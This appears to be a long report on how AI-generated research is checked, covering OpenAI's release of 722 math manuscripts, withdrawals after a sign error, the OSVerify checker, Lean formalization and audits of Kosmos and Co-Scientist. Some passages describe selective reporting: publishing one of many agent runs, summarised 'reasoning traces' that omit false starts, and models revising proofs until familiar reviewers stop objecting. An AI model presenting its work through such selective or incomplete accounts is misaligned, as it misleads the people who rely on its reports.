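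The audit's review of the result on quantum parallel repetition, which is about playing many rounds of a game at once, initially contained an error. One condition in the paper involves the probability of losing a round, written as *W* with a bar over it. Software that extracted the text from the PDF dropped the bar, so the auditors read it as the probability of winning and objected that the inequality pointed the wrong way. Their objection was correct for the formula they saw, but they withdrew it after looking at the typeset page.

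Sienicki and Sienicki disclose that they contributed to the reviews, including the one with the missing bar, and used generative AI to help write and check the summary. They also warn against counting the 18 documents as 18 independent reviewers. The absence of confirmed errors is little evidence of how good the reviewers were at finding them, because Lean had already filtered out false theorems. The reviews also did not settle questions of credit. Sienicki and Sienicki record a reservation about credit only for the permanent, while Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that the sphere-packing proof presented an argument from a 2016 paper as original.

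### Proving the result again

Mathematicians can confirm a theorem without checking its original proof if they prove it another way or prove a stronger result. The closest vector problem asks for the point of a lattice (a regular grid in *n* dimensions) nearest to a given point. One of OpenAI's August results shows that even an approximate answer, within a factor of *n*^(1/400), is hard to compute. A later paper proves this for any factor up to nearly *n*^(1/8). Any method that achieves the smaller factor also achieves the larger one, so the later theorem implies OpenAI's, provided both papers define the problem the same way and make the same assumptions.

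Other follow-up papers confirm less. Connes's rigidity conjecture is, roughly, that certain groups can be recovered from algebras built from them. A researcher using GPT-5.6 Sol independently found two different groups with the same algebra. This pair is enough to refute the conjecture, but it does not establish OpenAI's claim of an infinite family of such groups. Another paper determined which shapes reach the limit in Ehrhart's conjecture, which is a separate question from whether OpenAI's proof of the limit is sound.

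The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the conjecture that 3-SAT, a basic problem in logic, cannot be solved in less than exponential time. After OpenAI's AI refuted it in October 2026, researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Simpler proofs help confirm a result because more people can check them, and because simplifying an argument usually requires understanding it.

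The Courtade–Kumar conjecture has been proved in several quite different ways. It concerns someone who receives a string of random bits through a noisy channel and may keep only one bit of information about what arrived. According to the conjecture, keeping one of the received bits is as informative as any other choice. *From Formulation to Articulation* (Tian and Narayanan, 2026) describes three separate proofs by academic teams with AI help, and a fourth in OpenAI's collection. Lean has accepted OpenAI's proof and two of the academic ones. The theorem is therefore secure, but the remaining proof could still contain a mistake, because proving the theorem another way does not check that proof's steps.

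### How OSVerify looks for errors

AI checkers can read far more papers than specialists can. Most simply ask a model whether a solution is correct. OSVerify, which a team at Stanford released in October 2026, has one agent propose errors and another decide whether they are real. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, describe the process:

1. A model splits the solution in two and then splits each half again. Counting the whole solution and the halves, this gives up to seven overlapping pieces.
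2. The proposer examines each piece, with the full solution in view, and lists possible errors.
3. The validator takes one proposed error at a time and calls it not real, minor or substantial. It repeats this judgment 16 times.
4. Each proposed error is scored by how often the validator called it substantial. If the highest score reaches a set threshold, OSVerify rejects the solution.

The design relies on the observation that a model often fails to find an error but can recognize it when told where to look. Nie and colleagues tested this with gpt-oss-120b, a fairly weak open model from OpenAI, on solutions to First Proof problems. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfectly separating good from bad scores 1, the model scored 0.68 when judging whole solutions and 0.90 when judging specific errors. These figures are not strictly comparable, because people labelled the solutions and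 GPT-6 Astra labelled the errors.

Nie and colleagues then compared OSVerify with two other methods. A single judge gives one verdict on the whole solution, while voting collects 16 such verdicts and rejects the solution if enough are negative. Each method was allowed to reject at most 5% of the correct solutions. The table gives the share of wrong solutions that each method rejected under that limit, again with gpt-oss-120b.

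| Method | Putnam competition | Hard2Verify (competition-style problems) | First Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 0% | 54% | 0% |
| Voting | 38% | 69% | 36% |
| OSVerify | 70% | 85% | 58% |
| OSVerify with a specially trained validator | 90% | 83% | 62% |

The zeros mean that the single judge rejected more correct solutions than the limit allowed, so the only option was to accept every solution. On First Proof, voting did no better with 64 votes than with 16.

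Suppose again that 100 of 1,000 proofs are correct. Without a checker, experts read ten proofs per correct one. At the First Proof rates, and if 5% of correct proofs were wrongly rejected, they would read about seven after voting and five after OSVerify. OSVerify would halve the reading, but four out of five proofs the experts read would still be wrong. A stronger model might do much better. Nie and colleagues deliberately chose weak models to imitate problems too hard for the checker to solve.

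Nie and colleagues also give a rare measure of what human experts miss. They rechecked solutions in the Hard2Verify set, which experts with doctoral-level training had marked step by step. They found that five of the 42 solutions marked fully correct, or 12%, were wrong or incomplete, and a human expert confirmed the new marks. One of the five claimed that if a rectangle is cut into smaller rectangles, no three of which share a corner, the pieces must be parallel strips. This is false, because a rectangle two units wide and one unit high can be placed on top of two unit squares so that no three pieces share a corner, and these pieces are not parallel strips.

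### Eleven preprints and the Manin constant

Nie and colleagues also ran OSVerify with stronger models on eleven preprints from OpenAI's October release, each of which claims to solve a central problem in its field. It found a nontrivial mistake in every one. Human experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's own models had missed. The main conclusions survived revision, but someone who reused a step from one of the original proofs might have copied a mistake. The eleven preprints were not a random sample, so the result does not give an error rate for the whole release.

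*On The Manin Constant* (Chi, Liu and Nie, 2026) proves, with AI assistance, a conjecture by Yuri Manin about elliptic curves, which are a kind of cubic curve. The Manin constant relates two natural ways of measuring along such a curve, and Manin conjectured that it is always 1 or −1 for one distinguished curve in each family. According to Liu, twelve rounds of checking an early draft with Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found no error, and the human authors had not seen one either. OSVerify, running on the older GPT-5.6 Sol, found a mistake that affected three places and suggested how to repair them.

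If each of the twelve rounds had an independent 20% chance of finding the mistake, the chance that all of them missed it would be about 7%. Either each round's chance of finding it was lower, or the rounds tended to miss the same errors. Repeating the same kind of review may therefore help less than changing the method.

Liu describes a similar case in which a mathematician, Q. Tang, used GPT-6 Pro to draft a proof of a conjecture by Joel Kamnitzer. Codex reviewed the draft, and OSVerify then found a major error. GPT-6 Pro repaired it, and three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong. OSVerify then found another error that invalidated the proof. Developers should expect this when a model revises its work until familiar reviewers find no more errors.

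All these cases come from the developers of OSVerify, who had good reason to report the times their tool succeeded and others failed. Liu is an author of both the OSVerify paper and the Manin paper. Nobody has reported how often an ordinary review by Claude or GPT finds an error that OSVerify misses, and the comparison was not made at equal cost. Before choosing a checker, a developer would need to run OSVerify and an ordinary review on the same papers and have people judge the findings without knowing which tool made them.

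### How often the alarm is false

A checker that reported an error in every paper would have flagged all the papers containing the eleven mistakes. A checker's value also depends on how often it objects to something correct. Nie and colleagues report that experts confirmed the mistakes in the preprints, but do not say how many other objections the experts dismissed.

Nie and colleagues measured false alarms on competition problems. The thresholds behind the table above were set using the same solutions that the methods were tested on, which makes the results look better than they should. In a fairer test, the threshold was set using 100 other correct Putnam solutions. OSVerify then wrongly rejected two of 50 correct solutions and caught 45 of 58 wrong ones. With a looser threshold, it wrongly rejected three and caught 47. Two in 50 is 4%, but with so few solutions the true rate could be as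 high as about 14%. Long research papers contain many more sentences that a checker could object to, so the rate for them may well be different.

The record of AI checkers on published papers has improved quickly. In 2025, *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* tested models on 83 papers with 91 known errors, all serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors. Only 6.1% of its findings matched known errors, though some of the others may have been real errors that nobody had listed. Later that year, *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) introduced a checker built on GPT-5 to look for mistakes in published AI papers. *Auditing Optimization Papers with Agentic AI* reports that in an audit of this kind, experts confirmed 263 of 316 sampled findings, or 83.2%.

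Even at that rate, a long report is likely to contain a false alarm. If the findings are independent, a report with six of them has about a 67% chance of including at least one that is wrong. *Auditing Optimization Papers with Agentic AI* also lists typical weaknesses of AI reviewers: they dwell on minor issues, misread details and lack judgment about the paper as a whole. Of the people asked, 49.4% agreed that the AI had missed points a human reviewer would probably have caught.

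An AI judge that grades proofs against a reference solution can report false errors when the reference proves more than the problem asks. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), an AI judge compared AI proofs of propositions from Euclid with those in Thomas Heath's edition. Experts confirmed 26 of the errors it reported and overturned three. All three concerned two propositions about square numbers. The judge had marked the AI proofs down for leaving out cubes, which Heath's proofs cover but the propositions do not mention.

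### Recording who checked what

These kinds of review differ so much that a reader learns very little from the word "verified" alone. Tian and Narayanan propose a four-level scale for the reasoning in AI-assisted papers and apply it to 24 results in information theory (the mathematics of communication and data compression).

| Level | Who has checked the complete argument | Results |
|---|---|---|
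| A-0 | Nobody | 1 |
| A-1 | The authors or their collaborators | 6 |
| A-1 or A-2 | Experts whose independence is unclear | 1 |
| A-2 | An expert who had no part in producing the proof | 0 |
| A-3 | A proof assistant such as Lean | 7 |
| Unclear | The paper does not say enough | 9 |

None of the 24 results clearly reached A-2, the level most like traditional peer review, although these results are examples and not a random sample. Formal proofs were much more common. A likely reason is that an author can have an AI system write a Lean proof within days, while an outside expert has to agree to spend time on somebody else's paper.

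Computations have a separate scale, from N-0, where the proof does not depend on one, to N-3, where somebody has independently repeated the computation or a proof assistant has checked it. A result's computation can be better checked than its argument. One of the results estimates how much information can pass through a channel that randomly deletes bits. Rigorous arithmetic supports its numbers, which puts them at N-2. But its author said that AI agents had audited one another's work and that he did not fully understand the proof, so Tian and Narayanan infer A-0 for the argument that connects the numbers to the channel. Because a proof is only as reliable as its weakest necessary step, they consider the whole result provisional.

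A review by an AI checker does not raise a result on this scale. *Kac's Walk on Rotation Matrices Mixes in Θ(n²) Steps* (2026) treats its own proof the same way. The author developed the proof with GPT-5.6 Sol in about three days and repaired it in another day. Two outside AI-assisted audits then approved it, but the author regards their approval as a reason for further checking and presents the paper as a preliminary report until people have audited it. The scale may be a little strict here, since a clean report from a checker with a measured error rate is some evidence that a reader would want to know about, even if it does not replace an expert.

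Eigner and colleagues go further and propose a procedure, "verify, audit and attribute", for checking AI results claim by claim:

- **Verify.** A person fixes the wording of each claim. An AI system then writes a separate version for each of several tools, always from the fixed wording and never from another tool's code, and translates each version back into an ordinary sentence.
- **Audit.** An auditor, who may be another AI system, compares what the tools checked with what the person claimed. The possible verdicts are "faithful", "proof changed", "statement changed", "undecided" and "not proven". A person decides what to do about each mismatch.
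- **Attribute.** A report lists the decisions that changed the course of the work and whether a person or the AI made them. It does not give a percentage for the AI's share.

They tried the first step on two claims, using Wolfram Language, MATLAB and Lean. All three tools confirmed the first claim, that 6 divides *n*³ − *n* for every natural number *n*. The second was that the maximum of *x*e^(−*x*) for *x* ≥ 0 is 0.37. The true maximum is 1/*e*, or about 0.36788, so whether the claim is true depends on whether 0.37 is exact or rounded. The system identified this ambiguity before running any tool and tested both readings. Wolfram and Lean refuted the exact reading and proved the rounded one. MATLAB found the value 1/*e* but could not show that it was the maximum. The three runs took 39, 33 and 19 seconds.

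Splitting the claim was the right decision, because a system that picked the easier reading would have reported success on a claim the author might not have meant. But Eigner and colleagues did not run the audit or the attribution step on this example, and two short claims are not much of a test. The same AI also wrote the versions for all three tools, so they might have agreed even if it had misread a claim.

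### What each reviewer catches, misses and costs

AI checkers are cheap enough to run on every paper. Liu estimates that OSVerify takes one to five hours per paper and uses less than 10% of the weekly allowance of a professional subscription. A batch of 700 papers would need fewer than 70 weekly allowances, and the reviews could run at the same time. In the August audit, experts did 18 reviews for ten results and still left gaps. At that rate, the same batch would need 1,260 expert reviews.

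AI checkers are best at finding specific errors, such as a false lemma, a missing case or a theorem used outside its conditions. They have been less useful for judging whether a result is new or whether a simpler argument exists, and the nine readers of the unit-distance proof contributed most on those questions. Human experts are slow and sometimes accept wrong steps, as the re-marked Hard2Verify solutions show. An independent proof is strong evidence for a theorem, but it doesn't check the original paper, and a developer can't count on anyone producing one before a release.

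This suggests running an AI checker first and giving specialists the corrected papers, so that they don't spend time on errors a machine can find. The specialists should also get the checker's objections, since some of these will be false and the author's model may have changed a correct step in response. The checker and the specialists should both work from the typeset page or the source file, because one lost bar produced a convincing false alarm. Each specialist should also list the steps and cited theorems they accepted without checking, so that the next reader can start there.

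## The October 2026 release of 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 papers at once, more than any group of specialists could have read in the preceding weeks. The company left much of the checking until after publication, and the first corrections came within a day.

### Thirty-nine days from training to release

OpenAI began training the model on August 28. On September 1 it started the work that led to its Navier–Stokes proof, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). OpenAI described the model it used for the proof as "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra". Its October announcement linked the words "internal frontier model" to its Navier–Stokes post, so the manuscripts and the proof apparently came from the same model or versions of it. If training continued through September, the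 October results may come from versions of different strength.

On September 21, OpenAI announced that it had solved more than 100 open problems, but gave no details that outsiders could check. Fifteen days later, it uploaded 722 manuscripts to GitHub, a website for sharing code and documents, and sorted them into 372 families of results.

*OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue on Lance Fortnow's website, lists 103 of the families, mostly from theoretical computer science and combinatorics. One is titled "The Euclidean plane cannot be colored with five colors", which means that at least six colors are needed if no two points one unit apart may share a color. Another claims that two *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers can be multiplied in roughly *n*^(9/4) steps. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the release claims to prove 90 of the top 500 open problems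 in an AI-compiled ranking, and counts 78 counterexamples among the 372 results. Readers can sometimes confirm a counterexample by direct calculation, as with the Jacobian conjecture, but most of the other results are general proofs, which someone has to check from beginning to end.

People inside OpenAI did not yet understand many of the results. The company had consulted the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), nine mathematicians hosted at the Institute for Advanced Study who advise AI companies on releasing results. OpenAI promised to improve citations and exposition in future releases and to fund workshops on understanding the major results.

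### Why 372 out of 4,000 is not a solve rate

The model attempted about 4,000 research problems during testing, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026). OpenAI deserves credit for giving this number, since Adamczewski had found that reports of this kind usually leave it out. Dividing the 372 groups of results described in TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) by 4,000 gives 9.3%, but this isn't a success rate per problem, because a group can cover more than one. For example, one family in Fortnow's catalogue is about both the Courtade–Kumar conjecture and the Hellinger conjecture.

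Many of the groups also contain only partial progress. By Leech and colleagues' count, OpenAI claims full solutions for 63% of the 372 groups and solutions of special cases for another 27%.

| Which families count as solved | Families | Share of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| All published families | 372 | 9.3% |
| Full solutions and special cases | about 335 | 8.4% |
| Full solutions only | about 234 | 5.9% |

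Even the last figure assumes that every claimed full solution is correct and that each family answers exactly one of the problems posed. The true rate would be lower if some proofs are wrong, and higher if OpenAI held back correct solutions, perhaps because somebody had already published the theorem or the company was still checking the proof. Flawed problems should make less difference. Khaitan and colleagues had to drop five of their 92 geometry problems. If the same share of the 4,000 were unusable, removing those roughly 217 problems would raise the rate only from 9.3% to 9.8%.

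Leech and colleagues contrast the October figure with a 45% solve rate from OpenAI's earlier announcement, citing a post by the mathematician Elliot Glazer. At that rate the model would have solved 1,800 of the 4,000 problems. The two rates may describe different sets of problems, so they don't necessarily conflict. If the 45% refers to the same batch as the "more than 100" solved problems of September 21, that batch had a little over 220 problems, which may have been easier or more carefully chosen than the rest. OpenAI may also have counted a problem as solved in September once its own checks passed, and been stricter about what it published in October.

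So the apparent fall from 45% to 9% is not evidence that the model got worse or that the first figure was inflated. To make the two figures comparable, OpenAI would have to publish both lists of problems, the outcome of each attempt, and its reason for withholding any solution. A developer could avoid this dispute by choosing the problems, setting the budget and defining "solved" before the first run.

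### What three hours of computing means

OpenAI reports that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its top paid service. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate this at 1–20 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) and $100–$1,000 per result. On that estimate, the computing for all 372 results cost between $37,000 and $372,000.

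That leaves out the failures, if "average result" refers only to results that OpenAI published. If each of the 4,000 attempts used three hours, the total cost would be $400,000 to $4 million, or about $1,100 to $11,000 per published family. Failed attempts might have used more hours than successful ones, because a model that finds a proof can stop early.

Leech and colleagues conclude that the average rules out the swarms of 10,000 agents that OpenAI used for Navier–Stokes, and for most of the results it does. It can't rule them out for every result, because a single one that took 375 hours would raise the average over 372 results by only about an hour. OpenAI states that the quasi-Riemann result did not come from its standard procedure, which Leech and colleagues take to mean that it needed far more than three hours. Readers would learn more from the median and the maximum than from the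 average.

### 300 formal proofs and 419 written ones

By October 7, OpenAI had formalized 300 of 719 main results (42%), leaving 419 with only a written proof. The company apparently counted one main result per manuscript, since 719 manuscripts remained after the first three withdrawals.

In the repository's introduction, quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection*, OpenAI warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues." The catalogue marks the families that have a Lean proof, so readers can see what kind of evidence supports a theorem before using it.

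Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) quotes a Scientific American article that calls the results verified in Lean "all but certain to be correct". This is right about the formal statements, but Leech and colleagues wrote on October 10 that nobody had yet confirmed that these statements matched the original problems. The quasi-Riemann result was less open to this doubt than most because its statement is only nine lines long. Another GitHub user has repeated the Lean check.

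The unformalized papers are probably less reliable than the release as a whole. Suppose 5% of the 722 main theorems, or about 36, had a false proof that nobody could repair. None could be among the 300 with a faithful Lean proof, so all 36 would be among the other 422, an error rate of 8.5%. This doesn't make any particular unformalized paper suspect, because Mathlib may simply lack the definitions its subject needs, as it does for much of geometry.

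Papers that rely on one another carry an additional risk, because an error in one can invalidate the proof in another. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. One manuscript claims that the same is true for solutions in fractions. Leech and colleagues point out that its 62-page proof depends on two other new results from the release, which nobody had confirmed when they wrote. A specialist who found no error in those 62 pages could therefore still be wrong to accept the theorem. If each of the three papers independently had a 95% chance of being right, the chance that the whole proof is right would be 86%.

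### One wrong sign and three withdrawals

The first withdrawals involved a chain of this kind. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others used. OpenAI withdrew all three on October 7, less than 24 hours after the release.

The first manuscript claimed to prove one case of the Hodge conjecture, another of the Millennium Prize Problems. The case concerns Weil classes on one family of abelian eightfolds. An abelian eightfold is an eight-dimensional analogue of an elliptic curve, defined by polynomial equations. Mathematicians describe the shape of such a space partly through cohomology classes. The Hodge conjecture predicts that cohomology classes of a certain kind come from smaller pieces of the space that are also defined by polynomial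 equations. Weil classes are a well-known test of the conjecture because the standard methods don't reach them.

Many sign errors are harmless, and readers correct them without comment. But if an argument needs two terms to cancel, and they add up once the sign is corrected, everything after that line can fail. The manuscript is dated September 18, so OpenAI apparently had it for 18 days before the release without noticing the mistake.

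The three papers almost certainly had no complete Lean proofs of their main theorems. Such a proof would have given OpenAI a valid argument, and it could have rewritten the paper around it. Lean's kernel would have rejected the wrong sign, so an AI system formalizing the paper would have had to find another route or report that it was stuck.

The withdrawal leaves open whether the Weil classes behave as the Hodge conjecture predicts. The failure of one argument is hardly any evidence that they don't, and somebody might repair the faulty step or find a different proof. The two dependent theorems are also open, and a proof that avoids the faulty construction could still establish either one. OpenAI attached an explanation of the gap to each withdrawn paper, so anyone who wants to try knows where to begin.

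The company also revised 14 other manuscripts. It repaired proofs, corrected statements, clarified assumptions and dependencies, and updated one citation, according to *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), a report by the Chinese news outlet 金融界. A correction to a theorem's statement matters more than an updated citation, because anyone who has already used the old version needs to know that it changed.

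A Lean proof would not have prevented all of these revisions. As with the Navier–Stokes certificate, the written proof can need repair even when the theorem holds. A correction to the theorem's statement is a greater concern, because someone then has to check whether the formal version matches the old wording or the new one.

An OpenAI spokesperson described the corrections as part of an iterative process and said the company withdraws papers it cannot fix. Leech and colleagues also consider such repairs normal in advanced mathematics. That is fair, but mathematicians usually show a new proof to a few colleagues before making it public. In October, some of this early reading happened in public, after others could already cite the papers.

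### One prompt to one agent

Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that OpenAI said it obtained most of the results by giving a single prompt to a single AI agent. Slashdot puts the share at "almost all" and quotes Scientific American's comparison with the Navier–Stokes proof, which took 10,000 agents and millions of dollars in computing. Andrew Sutherland, a number theorist at MIT, considers the claim unverified until people can rerun the model.

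Outsiders have very little other evidence. OpenAI published the prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for ten results, which is under 3% of the families. Leech and colleagues object that OpenAI calls these summaries "reasoning traces", when they are compressed accounts of the attempts. A summary can leave out false starts, and a reader can't use it to confirm that nobody intervened. Since OpenAI chose which ten to show, they are also weak evidence about the other 362.

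Even if the claim is accurate, it doesn't specify what the prompt contained or how many times the model ran. "One prompt" could be a bare statement of the problem, or several pages with the relevant literature and a suggested method. The prompt could have gone to one copy of the model or to 50, with staff or another program picking the best answer. OpenAI had picked the best of several answers to some problems in its February First Proof attempts. The low average for computing is some evidence against a very large number of runs, if it includes any runs that OpenAI discarded.

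None of this affects whether a theorem is true, since Lean accepts or rejects a proof regardless of how many people helped write it. The claim matters to someone deciding how much credit the model deserves, or estimating what it would do with a new problem from a person who has no idea how to solve it. It also matters for the statistics, because a solve rate from single attempts measures something different from one based on the best of many. A developer that mixed the two couldn't use the result to predict either.

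In October OpenAI said it was working to release the model, but gave no date. Access alone would not show whether the model can solve the problems without help, because the 722 manuscripts are online. A model that can search the web could find the answers, and a later version might have been trained on them. A convincing rerun would use the September version without web access, on a random sample of the 4,000 problems, and record every attempt. Testers could also give the model new problems and see whether it solves them from one prompt at a similar rate. This would test the model's ability, but would not show how OpenAI produced the October papers.

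### Confirmations from later work

There had been three withdrawals and 14 revisions when Leech and colleagues wrote on October 10. The figure of 42% formalized also dates from that first week and has probably grown, since OpenAI said it would add Lean proofs as it obtained them. Some of the best evidence since then has come from people and AI systems that proved the same theorems, or stronger ones, in other ways.

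The clearest case is the quasi-Riemann result, a 199-page OpenAI paper claiming that neither the zeta function nor any Dirichlet *L*-function has a zero with real part above 7/8. The number theorist Frank Calegari, quoted by Leech and colleagues, called it "a very strong intermediate result" and said that nobody had imagined proving it without also getting the Riemann hypothesis. Six weeks later, Alpöge and Claude produced a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which lowers the limit from 7/8 to 1/2. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of primes below 10¹⁶ could differ from its predicted value by roughly 10¹⁴ according to the October result, but by only about 10⁸ according to the Riemann hypothesis.

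The November proof therefore confirms everything that the October quasi-Riemann paper claims about the zeros. At least four other papers in the release cite that paper. If they use only its main theorem, they no longer depend on whether its 199 pages are right, but somebody still has to check any intermediate lemma they borrow.

Another October family claimed a way to compute the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into waves, in slightly fewer than *n* log *n* steps. Maier (2026) reports in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...* that OpenAI went further on November 24, proving with a Lean certificate that about *n* times the square root of log *n* operations are enough in the standard model of such computations, and that no method can do better. The new proof settles whether *n* log *n* can be beaten, whether or not the October manuscript is correct. The Courtade–Kumar conjecture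 is equally secure because it has several independent proofs.

These confirmations cover only a few of the 372 families, and they tend to involve famous problems, which more people work on. A second proof may take much longer to appear for a less famous result in the catalogue, such as the bound on the number of states in a two-way automaton. Attention can also reveal faults, as it did in the eleven prominent preprints that OSVerify examined.

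### How many of the papers are wrong

Three of the 722 manuscripts (0.4%) were withdrawn. Including the 14 that were revised brings the total to 17, or 2.4%, but that figure counts an outdated citation the same as a proof that needed repair. Even the 0.4% is hard to interpret as an estimate of how many theorems lack a valid proof, because all three withdrawals trace back to one mistake. If two more papers had been built on the same construction, there would have been five withdrawals without any further errors by OpenAI's model.

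The 0.4% is a lower limit because OpenAI could withdraw only papers in which somebody had already found a fatal error. Suppose that by the evening of October 7 people had closely read 40 of the 422 papers without a Lean proof, including the three that were withdrawn. The error rate among those 40 would be 7.5%, and if the other 382 were equally reliable, about 29 of them would also contain fatal errors. If people had instead closely read all 422 and caught every fatal error, the rate would be 0.7%. Both cases produce three withdrawals, so telling them apart requires knowing which papers people read and how carefully, including the papers in which they found no errors.

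A quiet period after the first day is therefore weak evidence that few errors remain, because the specialists who could find them may not have started reading. Withdrawals also take time, since the company will first try to repair any gap.

An upper limit on the rate of fatal errors is harder to get. Those eleven preprints all kept their main conclusions after revision. If they were a random sample, that would rule out, at 95% confidence, only a rate above about 24%. They were not, so even this loose limit applies only to papers like them. Judging from this record, the fatal error rate among the papers without Lean proofs could be below 1% or above 10%. For the 300 with Lean proofs, the main theorems are very unlikely to be false as formally stated, and the remaining risk is that some of the formal statements don't match the claims in their papers.

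A random audit like the one described earlier would narrow the range considerably. If experts checked 60 of the 419 unformalized papers, chosen at random, and found every main proof sound, they could conclude with 95% confidence that at most 18 of the 419 are wrong. OpenAI could have commissioned the same kind of audit in September, when it already had more than 100 solutions and had not made any public.

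## Research results that no proof checker can settle

A claim that a drug kills cancer cells, or that a training method makes a model more honest, comes with no proof for Lean to check. Partly for this reason, *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests that AI may speed up formal and theoretical fields first. But AI systems already produce whole studies in biology, medicine and machine learning, and people have checked some of them.

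### Where an empirical result can go wrong

An empirical result can mislead even if every calculation behind it is right. The data may contain mislabeled samples or readings from a broken sensor. Somebody may also have tried twenty analyses and reported the one that gave the answer they wanted, whereas a proof is valid or invalid no matter how many failed attempts came before it. Checking an empirical result may require another team to grow new cells or follow new patients for months.

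Even honest analysts have to decide which cases to exclude and which variables to adjust for. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) gave AI agents the same data and hypothesis, but varied the model and the wording of the prompt. The agents often reached different conclusions about whether the data supported the hypothesis. Teams of human analysts disagree in the same way, but a developer can run an agent hundreds of times and publish only one of the results.

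An AI agent's expectations can also affect its conclusions. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) assigned agents opposing beliefs and gave them the same questions and data from political science, public health, psychology and biology. The agents often reached opposite conclusions, partly because they tried different analyses. A prompt that reveals the hoped-for answer may have a similar effect.

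### Kosmos, checked by its makers and by outsiders

Kosmos, from the company Edison Scientific, receives a dataset and a research goal, works for up to 12 hours and writes three or four reports. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (*Kosmos*, 2025) chose three reports they considered representative and took 102 statements from them. They asked outside scientists to check each statement by redoing the analysis or searching the literature, without seeing the code or papers Kosmos had relied on. The counts below are inferred from the published percentages.

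| Kind of statement | Share accurate | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Interpretation combining the two | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |
| All | 79.4% | 81 of 102 |

With 19 interpretations, the true rate for that kind could be from about 34% to 80%. Mitchener and colleagues think Kosmos probably scored low because it treated statistically significant results as scientifically important. Each discovery in a Kosmos report rests on about 25 claims. At 79.4% accuracy, about five of those claims would be wrong, and if errors were independent, only about one discovery in 300 would contain no errors.

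In one run, Kosmos's analysis was right but its interpretation was too strong. Kosmos studied the brain chemistry of cooled mice, and its estimates for the 15 most affected substances almost exactly matched those of a human team whose results it had not seen. It then concluded that the brain was recycling nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA, rather than making more from scratch. The data could not settle this, because they recorded how much of each substance was present at one moment, not how fast the brain was making it.

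Kosmos's makers compared the results of a run on perovskite solar cell manufacturing with a human team's preprint. Such agreement is evidence that Kosmos analyzed the measurements properly, but both analyses would share any fault in the measurements themselves. Two findings about brain cells had stronger support because they also appeared in data that other groups had collected, although one effect was smaller there.

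In *When AI Does Science*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) independently audited Kosmos on three hypotheses about radiation and cancer, one of which concerned two genes. They checked whether the genes Kosmos picked predicted the outcome better than random genes from the same data.

| Kosmos's claim | Result | Random genes or gene sets that did at least as well |
|---|---|---|
| Five DNA-repair genes predict how cells respond to radiation | Correlation of −0.40 in four cell lines | 75.6% |
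| The gene *OGT* predicts how far radiation turns down one group of genes | Correlation of 0.23 in 16 cell lines | 34.1% |
| The gene *CDO1* predicts how far radiation turns up another group | Correlation of 0.70 in 16 cell lines | 0.39% |
| Twelve genes predict the return of prostate cancer | Ranking score of 0.613 in 248 patients (0.5 is guessing) | 1.7% |

Nusrat and Nusrat called the first claim false and the one about *CDO1* well supported. They considered the prostate cancer result uncertain, because 37% of random gene sets did as well on a second measure, the size of the difference in risk.

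Data on only four cell lines could hardly have supported the first claim. Four cell lines can be ranked in 24 ways, so a perfect correlation in either direction would arise by chance 2 times in 24, or 8.3% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold. The result for *CDO1* may also be weaker than it looks. If the data covered 20,000 genes, 0.39% of them would be 78 genes, and finding one as good as *CDO1* would be unremarkable if Kosmos had searched them all for a good predictor. The audit used the same data as Kosmos, so it can't rule this out, but a test on new cell lines could.

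### Drug candidates that reached a laboratory

Google's Co-Scientist proposes hypotheses, has AI agents debate and rank them, and leaves the experiments to people. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025), Gottweis, Weng and colleagues tested its suggestions for treating acute myeloid leukemia, a blood cancer. Oncologists chose five drugs from its 30 top-ranked candidates, and three slowed the growth of leukemia cells. In a harder test, Co-Scientist had to find drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence of an effect on this cancer. Experts chose three, and one, KIRA6, worked.

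The laboratory measured the concentration of KIRA6 needed to halve cell growth. It was 10 nanomolar for one leukemia cell line and 180 nanomolar for the non-leukemia control cells, but 870 and 1,750 nanomolar for two of the other three leukemia lines. A dose high enough to halve the growth of those two lines would have slowed the growth of the control cells even more. Gottweis and colleagues suggest that the drug may work best against certain subtypes of the disease.

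Altogether, four of the eight drugs tested alone were active, but that does not mean half would work as treatments. One of the four, binimetinib, had already shown limited benefit on its own in a trial with heavily pretreated patients. The hit rate also needs to be compared with that of oncologists working without Co-Scientist. If they would also have picked active drugs half the time, Co-Scientist's suggestions did not improve the hit rate.

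Co-Scientist did well in two other fields. It proposed three biological targets for treating liver scarring, and drugs aimed at two of them reduced scarring in laboratory-grown liver tissue without poisoning the cells. Researchers also asked it how certain pieces of DNA that carry antibiotic resistance spread between species of bacteria. Its top-ranked answer matched the main finding of a study that had not yet been published, so people already had an answer to compare it with, as in First Proof.

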